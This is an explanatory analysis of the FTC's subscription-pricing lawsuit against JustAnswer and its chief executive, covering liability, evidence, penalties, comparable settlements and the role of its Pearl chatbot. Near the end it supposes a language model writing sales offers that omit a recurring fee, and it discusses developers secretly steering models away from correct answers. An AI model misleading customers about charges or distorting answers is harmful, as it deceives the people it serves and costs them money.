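Kurtzig may still argue that the FTC is blaming him for his position. A judge in the same federal district granted a similar motion from Mark Zuckerberg and dismissed all the claims against him as a corporate officer in litigation over Meta's alleged harm to young users, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the FTC was not a party to that litigation, and its complaint against Kurtzig connects him to the price wording itself. In April 2026, another federal court in California refused to dismiss a case brought partly under ROSCA against the maker of a messaging app and an individual, Hunter Rice, the FTC reports.

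Even if the company loses on every count, Kurtzig might not be held liable on all of them. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held the fuel-card company Corpay liable on all five of the FTC's counts but its chief executive, Ronald Clarke, on only four.

Judges can sometimes decide an executive's liability without a trial. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Noland, et al* (2021), the US District Court for the District of Arizona granted the FTC summary judgment on liability in its case against four people it accused of running a business called Success By Health. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2021) held a trial on whether three men were personally liable for deceptive practices.

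The FTC has a practical reason to sue individuals. An article on JD Supra explains that a person who is effectively the whole company could avoid an order by closing the company and opening another. The risk seems lower with JustAnswer, which has been in business for more than twenty years, but an order naming Kurtzig would also apply to any later business he ran.

### What Kurtzig allegedly saw

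The FTC quotes many internal documents, but it does not say that all of them reached Kurtzig.

| Evidence | Date | Who received it, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the A/B test and interviews about "plus a monthly plan" | 2021 | Executives, including Kurtzig |
| Customer service supervisor's walk-through of the purchase flow | July 2022 | Kurtzig, who had asked for staff feedback |
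| Message calling the sign-up flow "misleading" | July 2022 | A supervisor's subordinate |
| Message about "this silly $1 thing" | August 2022 | A teammate |
| Analysis of what cancelled customers said | September 2022 | No recipient named |
| Reply listing unclear membership terms as a major cost | October 2022 | A product manager |
| Survey of former customers | February 2023 | Executives, including Kurtzig |
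| Presentation on refunds and card disputes | 2023 | The executive team, including Kurtzig |
| Emails from customers who said JustAnswer had tricked them | No dates given | Kurtzig |

The clearest warning on the list came in July 2022, when JustAnswer, at Kurtzig's request, asked customer service employees what they thought of the purchase flow. One supervisor went through it as a customer would and reported that Pearl offered the $1 join fee but said "nothing about a membership charge", which caused a lot of confusion. She wrote that the charge on the payment form was "small enough to be missed" because customers assumed they already knew the total cost.

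Three and a half years later, the FTC made almost the same argument in its complaint. The supervisor's opinion matters because her department dealt with the customers who complained. The FTC says JustAnswer passed the feedback from her walk-through to Kurtzig.

The FTC also says she called the $1 claim misleading, but it quotes her only on confusion and small text. Kurtzig could say he understood her to mean that some customers were careless, or that the page needed tidying. He could add that an executive who wanted to stay ignorant would not have asked for the feedback, though having asked makes it hard for him to say that nobody warned him.

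According to the FTC, JustAnswer made no changes in response to the supervisor's concerns. But the agency also says that by about late 2022 some payment forms showed the monthly fee above the card fields, which JustAnswer could present as a response to her second point. The company has no such answer to her first point, since the FTC alleges that Pearl kept offering the join fee without mentioning the subscription.

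Employees were blunter in messages to each other. In July 2022 a customer service supervisor wrote to a subordinate that most complaints were about membership charges and that the company therefore knew its "current sign up flow is misleading". In August an employee who worked on the purchase flow told a teammate that customers "feel scammed". In October another employee told a product manager that JustAnswer did not make the membership and its charges clear at sign-up, so a large percentage of customers got in touch to cancel. The employee thought the company could easily avoid this and save money.

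The FTC does not allege that Kurtzig saw any of these three messages. They are better evidence against the company, which can hardly deny knowing what its supervisors and the people who built the page understood. Against Kurtzig, they mainly show that staff widely knew about the problem, which makes it less likely that he was unaware of it.

Some customers emailed Kurtzig to say they had expected a single payment of $1 or $5. He forwarded the complaints to customer service. Many chief executives would do the same, so a handful of these emails over several years would prove little. Hundreds would be hard to explain, but the FTC does not say how many he received.

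The 2021 test could be more damaging because the FTC alleges that Kurtzig acted on it. The agency says he and the company chose the version of Pearl's message without "plus a monthly plan" because the longer version reduced sign-ups. If the FTC can prove that he took part in that choice after reading the interview findings, it will have strong evidence that he knew about the misunderstanding before January 2022, when the alleged violations begin.

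The FTC says JustAnswer removed the monthly fee from the top of most payment forms in mid-2024. Davis+Gilbert lists "rolling back clearer versions of the disclosures" among the things Kurtzig allegedly did himself, but in the complaint, the FTC alleges only that the company made the change and, separately, that Kurtzig reviewed changes to the website. The FTC quotes no email in which he approved the mid-2024 change. Such an email would be powerful evidence, since he had by then allegedly received the test results, the walk-through, the survey and the presentation.

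Kurtzig does not appear to have answered these allegations publicly, except by filing his motion to dismiss. MLex's *JustAnswer responds to US FTC's unredacted ROSCA complaint* (2026) reports that the company defended its business practices in a statement. If the case continues, Kurtzig could say he honestly believed that the sentence above the payment button told customers enough. That would help him against a claim that he actually knew customers were misled, but less so if the court asked whether he had ignored repeated warnings.

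### Knowing that the practice was illegal

Section 5(m) of the FTC Act sets the test for civil penalties. The FTC must prove that a defendant broke ROSCA with "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the law prohibited it.

This requires more than the test for refunds. If Kurtzig knew that many customers misunderstood the $5 offer but he reasonably believed that the payment form complied with ROSCA, he could owe refunds but no penalty. Under the words "fairly implied", however, the court can consider what a reasonable person in his position would have known, so he could not escape a penalty simply by never asking a lawyer.

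To meet this test, the FTC alleges that JustAnswer had sold subscriptions through negative options for 21 years under Kurtzig's control and had in-house and outside lawyers who knew the FTC Act and ROSCA. It also cites the demand for documents it sent in February 2023. BakerHostetler treats these allegations, along with the complaints and the market research, as a guide to how the FTC tries to prove knowledge in penalty cases.

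They are good evidence that the defendants knew about ROSCA but weaker evidence that they knew their forms violated it. The 2023 demand was a request for information, and a company can receive one and still reasonably think it did nothing wrong. JustAnswer can also argue that, because judges treated Amazon's and Doxo's disclosures differently, it couldn't have known how a court would view its own.

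That argument became harder to make as courts criticised JustAnswer's own pages in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Those rulings were about arbitration, but they showed the company that judges thought its customers could miss small text on a payment page. So the FTC's case for penalties is probably stronger for 2024 and 2025 than for 2022.

Individuals can also owe civil penalties. The FTC reports that on 5 June 2026 a court entered a penalty judgment against the telemarketing company Day Pacer, a related company, and Raymond and Ian Fitzgerald. They appealed three weeks later.

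### How the FTC could recover customers' money

For decades the FTC obtained refunds for customers through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The section lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction, and judges had read it to allow repayment orders too. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, because an injunction governs future conduct and the section does not mention money.

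The facts resembled the allegations against JustAnswer. Scott Tucker's companies offered short-term loans that borrowers expected to repay once, with a fee. Small print allowed the lenders to renew the loans automatically, and charge again, unless the borrower opted out. A lower court had ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to get the money back, though it did not approve of the loans.

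The decision quickly affected other cases. In August 2021, the FTC asked a court to pause or drop its case against Corpay so that the agency could use its own administrative process. The court refused, and the order that the Eleventh Circuit upheld in 2026 was an injunction. In September 2021, a judge in another case dismissed the FTC's claim for money from the makers of Prevagen, a memory supplement.

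The FTC can still use Section 19 of the Act, which lets a court order refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts when a defendant breaks an FTC rule. Section 19 covers ROSCA violations because Congress chose to treat them as rule violations.

This makes the two ROSCA counts much more valuable than the first count. If the FTC proved only that Pearl's message was deceptive under Section 5, it could get an injunction in this lawsuit but no refunds. To get refunds, it would then have to win an order in an administrative case and return to court to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

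Claims under Section 19 must be brought within three years of the violation. The FTC sued on 13 January 2026, so its claim for refunds would normally reach back only to 13 January 2023, a year after the alleged violations began. The defendants may have agreed to suspend the limit during the investigation, as companies often do, but the complaint does not mention an agreement. Without one, the FTC could still argue that someone who joined in 2022 should recover the monthly charges taken after the cut-off, since ROSCA prohibits charging people without their informed consent.

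The limit may simplify the case against Kurtzig. He had allegedly received the test results and the supervisor's feedback by early 2023, and the survey followed in February. So most of what he allegedly knew would predate most of the charges the FTC could recover. But some forms stated the monthly fee more clearly until about mid-2024, which would make a violation harder to prove for the first part of the period.

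Section 19 allows refunds to compensate customers but rules out punitive damages. JustAnswer could argue that people who got a useful answer from a vet or lawyer lost little. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind a federal court in San Francisco, rejected a similar argument in 1993 in *FTC v. Figgie International*, a case about home heat detectors. It held that customers misled into buying the devices could claim full refunds even if the devices had some value. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions don't bind that court, has been less generous to the FTC. In June 2025 it upheld a seller's liability over late pandemic supplies but reversed part of the award, and the revised order of March 2026 covered goods that never arrived.

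The size of any refund would depend on how long misled customers kept paying. Suppose there were 200,000 of them, the smallest number that fits the FTC's phrase "hundreds of thousands", and each paid $65 a month. They would have lost $13 million in subscription fees if they all cancelled after the first charge, or $156 million if they all paid for a year. The court would also have to allow for money that JustAnswer or the banks had already returned.

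### Why the maximum penalty is a poor guide

Civil penalties go to the government and come on top of refunds. In January 2025 the FTC adjusted the maximum for inflation to $53,088 per violation, and any later adjustment would change the sums below by only a few per cent.

The law does not say exactly what counts as one violation when a website signs up thousands of people in the same way. If each of the 200,000 customers counted once, the maximum would be:

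200,000 × $53,088 = about $10.6 billion

If each monthly charge counted as a separate violation and every customer paid three, the maximum penalty would be almost $32 billion. Under the Act, each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule is also a separate violation. Counting the 1,473 days from 1 January 2022 to the filing of the complaint gives a maximum of about $78 million, roughly one four-hundredth of the per-charge figure.

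None of these figures predicts what a judge would order. The Act requires the court to consider how blameworthy the defendant was, any history of similar conduct, its ability to pay and how the penalty would affect its ability to stay in business. A penalty of $10.6 billion would come to more than $50,000 per customer, while most of the customers in the examples above lost a few hundred dollars at most.

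Settlements are a better guide to the size of a penalty than the theoretical maximum. Amazon's $1 billion penalty came to about $29 for each of the 35 million customers the FTC estimated were affected. The maximum matters mainly in negotiations, because even a small chance of a ruinous penalty gives a company a reason to settle.

### What other companies have paid

The FTC and the Justice Department have recently brought several subscription cases that overlap with this one. Most also involve cancellation practices, which the FTC does not challenge at JustAnswer.

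| Company | Main accusations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Hid the fee for ending a yearly plan early and made cancelling difficult | Settlement worth $150 million; final order in April 2026 |
| Instacart | Made false "free delivery" claims and charged people after free trials without proper consent | $60 million in refunds; settlement announced in December 2025 |
| Chegg | Made cancelling difficult and kept charging people who had asked to cancel | $7.5 million; settlement announced in September 2025 |
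| Uber | Charged people for Uber One without consent and made cancelling difficult | Trial set for 2027 |
| Genesis Tech | Turned small charges into costly subscriptions and made cancelling difficult | Sued in June 2026 |

The Adobe case is the most useful precedent for Kurtzig because the government sued two executives, Maninder Sawhney and David Wadhwani, along with the company. The FTC describes the agreed order as a permanent injunction and judgment "against defendants", without listing separate terms for each, so the $150 million figure reported by AARP does not show whether either man paid anything. Adobe is also a much larger company than JustAnswer, and its case centred on a fee that customers discovered when they tried to cancel.

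Instacart's case was closer on the facts, because its shoppers, like JustAnswer's customers, allegedly saw an attractive price first and a larger charge later. The FTC said Instacart advertised free delivery but added a mandatory service fee, and did not properly tell customers that a free trial of its Instacart+ membership would become a paid subscription. The FTC did not sue any executives, and the settlement required the company to stop misrepresenting delivery costs, disclose subscription terms clearly and get customers' express informed consent.

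Chegg, which sells study help to students, paid far less. The FTC alleged that it kept charging nearly 200,000 people after they asked to cancel, and the order required it to offer a simple way to cancel. Again, the FTC sued only the company. A request to cancel is clearer proof that a particular customer did not want to be charged than anything in the JustAnswer complaint, so Chegg's low payment suggests that strong evidence does not necessarily lead to a large settlement.

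Chegg paid about $38 for each customer the FTC said was affected, and Amazon's refunds and penalty came to about $71 per customer. At those rates, JustAnswer would pay roughly $8 million to $14 million for 200,000 customers. For 388,000 customers, roughly the number of complaints tagged between January 2022 and July 2024, it would pay $15 million to $28 million. Two settlements are a weak basis for a forecast, and JustAnswer's monthly fees were higher than Amazon's or Chegg's, which could push the amount up.

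Neither pending case can provide a figure yet. *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups* (Levine, 2026) reports that Uber denies the allegations, which include a cancellation process of up to 23 screens, and that the trial is set for 2027. The FTC sued Uber without seeking civil penalties, then added them in December 2025, when 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the case. The agency has not named an Uber executive as a defendant.

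The Genesis Tech case, which covers the Universe Group apps, involves pricing much like JustAnswer's. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month and a personality quiz that ended at a credit card form. The FTC seems to have treated that case as more urgent. *FTC sues Genesis Tech for running unlawful subscription schemes* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the agency had halted the alleged scheme. The FTC's June 2026 status report lists no request for an emergency or preliminary order against JustAnswer, which has been able to keep selling subscriptions during the case.

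In settlement talks, the FTC could drop its claims against Kurtzig in return for more money from JustAnswer, or insist that the order bind him personally. Doxo's $2.1 million settlement resolved claims against two of its co-founders as well as the company, Law360 reports.

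## How far this is a case about AI

NPR, the US public radio network, reported on the lawsuit, and Michigan Public ran the story under a headline about an "AI search engine". The story opened with Pearl.com, where a language model answers questions and a human can check the result, then turned to the subscription charges. In its announcement that day, the FTC called JustAnswer an "online question-and-answer service" with misleading prices. It listed JustAnswer.com and three of the company's advice sites but did not mention Pearl.com, the chatbot or AI.

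NPR had some grounds for this description. Kurtzig runs both services, and both use the name Pearl. The FTC's complaint lists Pearl.com among the sites that led customers to JustAnswer's payment form. JustAnswer also promotes itself as a pioneer of "conversational AI". Someone who typed a question into one of its pages and got a reply mentioning their dog by name could reasonably think they were using an AI product.

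The dates support the FTC's description. The alleged violations began in January 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the test of "plus a monthly plan" took place in 2021. JustAnswer did not offer AI answers on Pearl.com until December 2023, and then only about pets, so for almost two years the alleged conduct did not involve an AI search engine.

Lior Strahilevitz, a University of Chicago law professor who studies manipulative web design, told NPR that the case showed the age-old problem of people missing the fine print before they buy. He said such designs can be very profitable because some customers never notice the charges or are slow to ask for a refund. A paper order form with charges in the fine print could be profitable for the same reasons.

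The FTC's label therefore fits its allegations better, but it leaves out the chatbot, which delivered the price claim at the centre of the case.

### How Pearl.com works

JustAnswer tried the service on pet owners first and extended it to health, law, finance, cars and dozens of other subjects in March 2024. The company's press release, JustAnswer's *New free service ensures AI answers are vetted by verified human experts* (2024), describes these steps:

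1. The customer types a question and receives an answer generated by ChatGPT.
2. The customer can ask for a free review of that answer.
3. An Expert in the field reads the conversation and gives the answer a "Trust Score" from 1 (least confidence in its accuracy) to 5 (most).
4. A customer who still has concerns can pay to talk to an Expert.

A customer who saw a score of 1 would know not to rely on the answer but would still need a better one, and so would have a good reason to pay. The free service could therefore lead people to the paid one, which may be why the FTC listed Pearl.com with the company's other landing sites.

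By February 2025 the company was describing Pearl.com as an AI search platform. That summer, Pearl's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2025) said that Expert reviews were still free and that conversations with Experts started at $55 "plus a join fee". It compared this price with $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro but did not say whether the $55 was also monthly. The phone payment form that the FTC captured in August 2025 appears to show a monthly fee of $55, so this may have been the same subscription. If so, the article gave the larger charge first but did not say that it would recur.

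According to the article, Pearl.com had received more than 55,000 queries, and Experts had carried out more than 7,000 reviews. By comparison, about 238,000 JustAnswer customers disputed a card charge in 2022 alone. Even if every query had come from a different person who went on to subscribe, the AI search site could account for only a small part of the harm the FTC alleges.

JustAnswer now aims much of its marketing at other businesses. On a page for corporate customers, its Pearl brand offers an AI answer alone, an AI answer checked by an Expert, or a checked answer followed by a live conversation. Businesses can add these to their own websites or connect them to AI agents. Pearl's blog posts from October and November 2026, all written for companies, cover legal intake chatbots, retail sales and human review of AI agents. Pearl.com was still online in May 2026, when it hosted the company's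 ranking of AI models.

### What the company claims for its AI

In the 2024 press release, Kurtzig presented Expert reviews as protection against AI misinformation. On safety, money and well-being, he said, "we believe in certainty, not chance." Pearl (2025) went further in an article about its advisers and told business partners that Experts' checks ensured "no AI hallucinations", meaning no invented answers stated with confidence.

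*Beyond ChatGPT* is less consistent. It says in one passage that medical experts fact-check every medical response, but in another that an Expert checks an answer if the user wants it. The usage figures fit the second description, because the site had received more than 10,000 medical queries but Experts had done only about 7,000 reviews across all subjects. Experts reviewed roughly one answer in eight across the whole site, assuming each review covered a different query.

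The same article says that people rated Pearl.com's AI 22% more helpful than ChatGPT and that it has a "67% accuracy rate in professional domains compared to ChatGPT". It does not say who gave the ratings or what questions they used, and the second claim is unclear. If it means that 67% of the answers were right, the other 33% were wrong, which would be only slightly better than the 37% error rate that Kurtzig attributed to AI in general in a Pearl blog post in February 2025.

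The company has given more detail about its tests of other firms' AI. Pearl's *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026) tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others on about 510 questions about business, health, law, pets and technology. Credentialed experts had already answered the questions. Every model received the same prompt, and the company scored the replies from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, judgment and whether they put the most important points first. The company had not published the questions before, so developers could not have trained their models on them.

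OpenAI's GPT 5.5 came first with 72.7% "expert alignment", and the next three models scored within one percentage point of it. The best score in a single field was 80.9%, in business. Some widely used models scored about 20% in fields such as law and health. Giving models more time to reason raised scores by 1 to 2.6 points.

The results are not enough to support Kurtzig's conclusion that a professional would not trust the answers. Two vets can give different but sensible advice about the same dog, so a model that agrees with one of them 73% of the time might be doing about as well as the other. To show that AI falls short of experts, the company would need to score a second group of experts on the same questions, and its announcement reports no such comparison. The announcement also does not explain how the company converted scores from 1 to 5 into percentages.

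The gaps between the leading models are too small to mean much with 510 questions. In an October 2026 post, Pearl reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 7.3 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may be worse at this kind of question, or the test may be unreliable.

The company sells human checks of AI answers, so it benefits when AI does badly. The May announcement gives no score for Pearl.com itself, with or without an Expert's review, so the test cannot show whether the company's own product is accurate.

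### What the FTC alleges about the chatbot

The FTC never uses the term "artificial intelligence" in the 100 numbered paragraphs of its complaint. It describes Pearl only as a chatbot that customers had to use and that showed them the $1 or $5 offer. It does not say what technology produced the chatbot's messages.

All three of the FTC's counts are about what customers had to pay and whether they agreed to it. The FTC does not allege that Pearl.com's answers were wrong or that the company misdescribed its AI. It also accepts that the Experts are real, describing them as people "whose credentials have been verified by JustAnswer". Answer quality comes up only in the survey of former customers, as one of several reasons for negative responses.

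JustAnswer could therefore lose even if it proved that all its answers were excellent. A customer who got bad advice from Pearl.com's AI would gain nothing from an FTC victory unless the company had also charged them for a subscription they did not know about.

The FTC could have put more emphasis on how JustAnswer presented the chatbot. In screenshots from June 2022 and January 2023, it is called "Pearl Wilson" and has the title of Expert's or Veterinarian's Assistant. By December 2024 it was labeled "Pearl Chatbot", but text further down the page still invited customers to tell the vet's assistant what was wrong "so that she can find" the right vet. Some customers may have thought a person was quoting them the price. The FTC does not allege this, and would need evidence of what customers believed about Pearl to do so.

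### Other kinds of deception involving AI

A company can also deceive people about what an AI product does. The FTC sued Air AI, a seller of conversational AI and related business opportunities, in August 2025, accusing it of making false claims about how much buyers would earn and whether they could get refunds. Air AI settled in March 2026. To bring a similar case over Pearl.com, the FTC would have to compare promises such as "no AI hallucinations" with the answers people received. The JustAnswer complaint contains no such evidence.

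False or distorted answers are a separate problem. On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy on them, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by 31 July. An executive order had required the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change their models' output because of state laws. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft departed from the FTC's earlier work on AI, which had mostly dealt with exaggerated claims about what products could do.

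As Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains, the FTC argues in the draft that AI companies' advertising has led people to expect the best answer the technology can give, so a company that secretly steers a model away from a correct answer may be deceiving its users. The FTC says one possible motive is complying with Colorado's AI law, but that this would be no excuse. A company might avoid the problem by being truthful about what it has designed the model to do.

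The draft policy is narrower than its title suggests. Ordinary mistakes and hallucinations would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026). If Pearl.com's AI accidentally gave the wrong dose of a dog's medicine, the draft alone would not make that a violation. But if the company had promised that its answers contained no such mistakes, the error would be evidence that the promise was false.

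JustAnswer's alleged deception is about the price of a service provided by people, and the chatbot was only the means of conveying it. The FTC could have brought much the same three counts if JustAnswer had put "join for $5" at the top of an ordinary web form. To prove them, it would not have to test a model or call an AI specialist as a witness.

### Whether people trust a price more when a chatbot gives it

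The same wording might affect customers differently on a web form. Most people who see "$5" on a poster outside a vet's surgery suspect a catch. They are more likely to take $5 as the price if the receptionist asks about the dog, says the vet can help and then asks for the money. Pearl's role was closer to the receptionist's, because it gave the figure at the end of a conversation in which customers had already put some effort into explaining their problem.

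Customers also had to chat with Pearl to reach the payment form, whereas they could have ignored a banner. So the claim would have reached almost everyone who signed up, even if a chatbot is no more persuasive than a banner.

A JustAnswer supervisor's view supports the comparison with a receptionist. After going through the screens in 2022, she thought customers reached the form believing they already knew the total cost. If she was right, they treated Pearl's message as information rather than advertising.

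Other customers may have trusted Pearl less because it was a chatbot. Someone used to clumsy automated assistants might click through the questions without reading them and look for the price on the form. The message's position and size could also explain the effect. On a computer, the offer stayed in view beside the payment form, and a banner in the same place might have misled just as many people.

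The complaint does not contain enough evidence to choose between these explanations. JustAnswer's 2021 test compared two messages that both came from Pearl, so it measured the effect of four words, not of the chat. The company also tested a heading about the customer's own laptop problem, which could show whether personalization increases sign-ups, but the FTC does not report the result.

A suitable experiment would show one group a price in a chat message and another group the same price in a banner, with the same type and position, and then ask people what they expected to pay. A third group could see the chat message labeled "Pearl Wilson" instead of "Pearl Chatbot". If people who saw the chat underestimated the price more often, sellers that use chatbots would need to display their corrections more prominently than other sellers do.

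The FTC can win this case without such an experiment. Its results would matter more for future cases, as more companies use chatbots to sell.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words

JustAnswer probably wrote Pearl's price message in advance. The FTC went through the chat in December 2024 and March 2025 with questions about two pets, one coughing and one itching. Pearl adapted some of its replies to each animal, but the sentence offering the form for $5 was the same both times. The company had also tested the wording of Pearl's offer in 2021.

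Suppose instead that the company had told a language model to guide people to the payment form, and the model had written the offer separately for each customer. A customer who read "join for $5" would see the same words and pay the same charges, so the net impression of the offer would be the same. ROSCA has no exception for sellers that leave disclosure and consent to software.

JustAnswer does not appear to have argued otherwise, and its own marketing would make that argument awkward. A July 2025 post on the Pearl blog said that AI was already subject to many existing laws. Another, in October 2026, warned businesses about chatbots that give customers the wrong refund policy: "nobody blames the model. They blame your company." The company also publicised a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, Pearl's *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025), in which 57% of adults held AI platforms legally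 responsible for inaccurate answers.

It would be harder to prove what customers were told if an AI model generated the messages. With a script, the FTC can take a few screenshots and argue that everyone saw the same offer. A generated message might include the monthly fee for one customer and omit it for the next, so the agency would need records of the conversations to find out how often the fee was left out.

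It could also be harder to show what the company knew. JustAnswer can hardly say it was unaware of a sentence it had tested. A company whose model invented a misleading offer might not know about it at first, which could protect the company from civil penalties and its chief executive from having to pay refunds. That defence would weaken as complaints came in. If they came as fast as JustAnswer's agents logged them, the company would soon have reason to read what its chatbot was telling people.
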